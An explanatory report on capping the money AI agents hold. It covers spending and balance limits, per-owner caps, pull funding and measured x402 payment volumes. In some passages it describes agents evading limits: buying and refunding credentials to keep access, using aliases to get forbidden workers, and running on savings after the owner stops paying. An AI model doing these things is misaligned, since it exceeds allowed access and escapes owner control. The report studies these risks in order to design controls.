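Suppose the shop owner's agent starts earning $150 a day by selling translations. If it spends everything it earns, its balance stays the same. If the owner limits its spending to $100 a day, the balance grows by $50 a day and reaches $1,500 after 30 days. A stricter limit of $50 a day would raise that to $3,000.

A balance cap limits how much an agent can hold. If the cap is $500 and the wallet returns any excess to the owner, an agent that starts with an empty wallet and gains $50 a day reaches the cap on day 10. After that, the wallet sends the owner $50 a day, for a total of $1,000 by day 30, and the agent can keep working.

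The effect on the whole agent economy depends on who buys from the agent and who sells to it. The table assumes the agent earns $150 a day either way and spends as much as it is allowed.

| Customers | Suppliers | Daily change in the total, no spending cap | Daily change with a $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | None | Rises by $50 |
| People | Other agents | Rises by $150 | Rises by $150 |
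| Other agents | People | Falls by $150 | Falls by $100 |
| Other agents | Other agents | None | None |

When the agent buys from people, the cap stops $50 a day from leaving the agent economy. When it buys from other agents, the cap only changes which agent holds the money. The cap doesn't lower the total in any of the four cases. A cap could lower the total indirectly if the agent needs its purchases to keep earning, as when an agent that runs a vending machine can't restock it.

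Spending limits are more useful when an agent only buys things and draws on its owner's account. Each payment to a selling agent then brings new money into the agent economy, so limiting the agent's spending also limits how much money enters. An agent that may spend $50 a week for 12 weeks can bring in at most $600, and a thousand such agents at most $600,000. That maximum rises each time owners renew their agents' authority to spend, and it doesn't count money from people who buy from agents directly.

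### A thousand capped agents

A balance cap on each agent doesn't limit the total value agents can hold unless something also limits the number of agents. With a cap of $500 each, a thousand agents can hold $500,000. Copying software costs very little, so an owner who wants to keep $10,000 in agent wallets can run 20 agents.

A cap on each owner's total closes this gap. If an owner's agents may hold $500 between them, adding more agents doesn't raise the limit. Enforcing the cap requires knowing which agents belong to which owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses a similar problem, in which one person creates many fake identities to claim more than a fair share of a resource. It suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. Two systems already check this: BrightID looks at a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris.

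*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent's identity to a verified legal owner before the agent can trade, including agents that other agents create. A business could still register ten subsidiaries and claim a cap for each, unless the rules treat companies under common ownership as one.

Even then, the total would grow with the number of owners. To hold it at $5 million, a regulator could allow 1,000 owners $5,000 each. If 9,000 more joined, the regulator would have to turn them away, raise the total or cut everyone's cap to $500. Cutting the cap would force existing owners to withdraw money whenever newcomers arrived.

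### Should agents hold money at all?

One alternative is for agents to hold no money. PYMNTS argues that a company's treasury can keep its cash in one place and authorize software to make approved payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) questions some developers' claim that cryptocurrency wallets make agents autonomous. A wallet lets an agent transact without a person approving each payment, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or prevent an administrator from shutting it down. Software can also use ordinary financial systems.

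With this kind of pull funding, every agent would comply with any balance cap because its balance would always be zero. The value would build up in the accounts of owners and sellers instead. If the translation agent's $150 a day goes into the shop's bank account, the account gains $4,500 in 30 days before expenses. An agent with authority over that account can spend the money as easily as money in its own wallet, up to its spending limit. A regulator who wanted to know how much money agents control would have to count what they can draw on as well as what they hold.

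Sharing accounts can also reduce balances without reducing activity. Xiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, with ten per owner. When each owner's agents shared one account, they needed 23% to 46% less idle money than with separate wallets. The full AgentBank design, which also pools money across owners, reduced idle money by 52% to 77%. The researchers invented the payment patterns, so real savings could differ. But if agents can make the same purchases with a quarter to a half of the money, a cap on balances may do little to limit how much they trade.

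Owners also have reasons to let agents hold some money. A thief who breaks into a small prefunded wallet can't reach the owner's other savings. An agent that sells goods or services can pay suppliers from its revenue without access to the owner's account. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. The owner could post the bond instead, but the money would still have to be set aside.

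The main risk is that an agent with savings can keep running after its owner stops paying for it. With $500 and running costs of $40 a day, it could last 12 days with no revenue. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding once its expected revenue covers its costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent may need only a small balance, so a balance cap might not stop it. But the paper notes that the agent still depends on a particular computer or account, and shutting that down can disable it regardless of its balance.

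### Value that payment limits don't count

An agent can stay within both a spending limit and a balance cap while it accumulates other things of value. Suppose it earns $100 a day and spends all of it on prepaid computing credits. After 30 days it has $3,000 of credits and has never held more than $100 in cash. It could also buy goods for resale, or do $1,000 of work for a customer who pays 60 days later, and a balance cap would not count the $1,000 until the customer pays.

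The access an agent buys can matter more than the amount it spends. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery all pass their checks, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks, neither of which the payment record would show.

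Zhu and Wang also consider refunds, which may leave access in place. If refunds restore the budget, an agent with $20 could buy and return credentials at five sellers and end up with five live credentials and its original $20. Budget checks also miss resources that are free. In another of the paper's examples, an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free workers, although its owner's rules allow only one.

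Zhu and Wang propose holding each new resource in quarantine until a separate program has checked what it can do. The program also compares the resource with everything else the agent has acquired, so it can enforce a limit of one worker or prevent an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together. It doesn't put a dollar value on the powers it limits. In tests using sequences of events that Zhu and Wang designed themselves, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The protection works only if the agent cannot obtain resources by another route.

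Reputation could also be worth money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents without assets could use their reputations as collateral, so failing to repay a loan would damage an agent's record. An agent with an empty wallet might then be able to borrow a substantial sum.

Price changes can also alter the value of an agent's holdings without any payment. An agent with a $100 spending limit can buy $100 of tokens and gain $900 if they rise to $1,000. Yu, Zhao and Sui (*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, 2026) studied cryptocurrency projects that present AI agents as investors. Many of these projects issue their own token, whose price may have little to do with what the agent holds. The tokens of one project, Axelrod, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, while the assets the agent managed never exceeded $2,244. Whether Axelrod exceeded a cap could therefore depend on whether the cap counted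 its own tokens at market price or only its other assets. In thin markets, the market price can also overstate what tokens would sell for, as with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, which sold for far less than their value on paper.

*ClawCoin* points out that the same stablecoin balance buys more or less computing as prices change. If the price of computing halves, an agent with a $500 cap can buy twice as much of it.

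### What an effective cap would need

Payment controls could bound the money in an agent economy if they did all of the following:

- limit how much owners deposit and how much agents receive from people outside
- cap balances, and return or refuse any excess
- add up the balances of all agents with the same owner, and limit the number of owners
- leave agents few ways to pay or hold money outside the system

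Funding and receipt limits only slow the growth in the total value agents hold. If at most $10,000 a day can enter and nothing leaves, the total can still reach $3.65 million in a year. The balance caps limit the total itself. With *n* owners and a cap of *k* dollars per owner, agents can hold at most *n* × *k* dollars.

Refusing money is harder on a blockchain than at a bank because anyone can usually send tokens to a wallet without the owner's consent, as strangers did with Lobstar Wilde. A wallet provider could send the excess back or move it to the owner's account, but the agent might spend it first. A smart contract could instead prevent the agent from using anything above the cap.

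The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Over the 280 days that Ling and colleagues studied, x402 carried $44.1 million on Base through signed USDC transfers. All transfers of this kind totaled $772.1 million, though much of that may be unrelated to agents. An agent could avoid a cap that applied only to x402 by making the same transfer outside the protocol, or by using another stablecoin, a card or an exchange of services.

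Current products meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | What products offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on funding | The owner chooses each deposit, and one Coinbase wallet prevents the agent from adding funds | A ceiling on the owner's deposits over time |
| Limits on receipts | The main limits at Coinbase, Circle, Fireblocks and AWS apply to outgoing payments | A ceiling on what an agent can earn or be given |
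| A balance cap | The balance of a prefunded wallet limits what the agent can spend | A ceiling on the balance itself |
| Totals per owner | Stripe can set one spending limit for all of a cardholder's cards | Totals across companies, and totals for holdings |
| Few outside routes | One Coinbase wallet pays only x402 services | A way to stop the owner opening another wallet elsewhere |

These gaps are understandable, because the products are meant to protect owners from losses, and owners rarely object to high earnings. AgentBank has the same gap. Its rules limit the size of each payment, total spending over a period, who can be paid and when, but an account can receive any amount.

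A shared record of spending, like the one EMVCo proposes for cards, could help identify agents with the same owner. To cap accumulated value, it would also have to record balances and incoming payments, and include stablecoin wallets. The companies running it would also face the commercial pressure described earlier to raise limits, because they lose business when a limit blocks a transaction.

### How much money is there now?

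The best data cover payments made through x402. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They traced where wallets got their money and where it went next, and found that 54% of the value went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. At most $20.3 million could be genuine trade.

The researchers could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to sellers in the main public catalogue. Some sellers outside the catalogue are probably genuine, so the true figure is between these two amounts.

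Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. The Machine Payments Protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. More recently, Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million x402 transfers worth $367,950 in the week of 17 August. That averages about four cents per transfer, and a year at the same weekly rate would total about $19 million.

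These payments don't yet look much like an economy in which agents trade with one another. Ling and colleagues found that money moves almost entirely one way, from buyers to sellers. This suggests that few wallets both buy and sell through x402, so there may be few agents like the translation seller, whose savings grow because of a spending limit. The pattern doesn't show that the payments are fake, since ordinary shops and their customers would produce a similar one.

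Figures for holdings are much scarcer. Of the agents Yu and colleagues measured, the trading agent ai16z, later renamed Eliza, had the largest holdings, which peaked at $23.0 million and had fallen to about $139,000 by 30 November 2025. The peaks for ten such agents add up to $27.2 million, so the ten never held more than that at one time. These sums depend heavily on the prices of small cryptocurrencies, and the researchers could not confirm whether software or people had made the trades.

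GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain project, reports that the analysis company Chainalysis found larger balances in x402 wallets than in typical wallets on Base. GOAT Network gives no dollar amount, and nobody seems to have published a total for ordinary agent wallets. Researchers could add up the public balances of the 491,587 wallets that Ling and colleagues found paying through x402 on Base. They would still have to work out which ones agents control, and they would miss any money that agents can draw from their owners' bank accounts.
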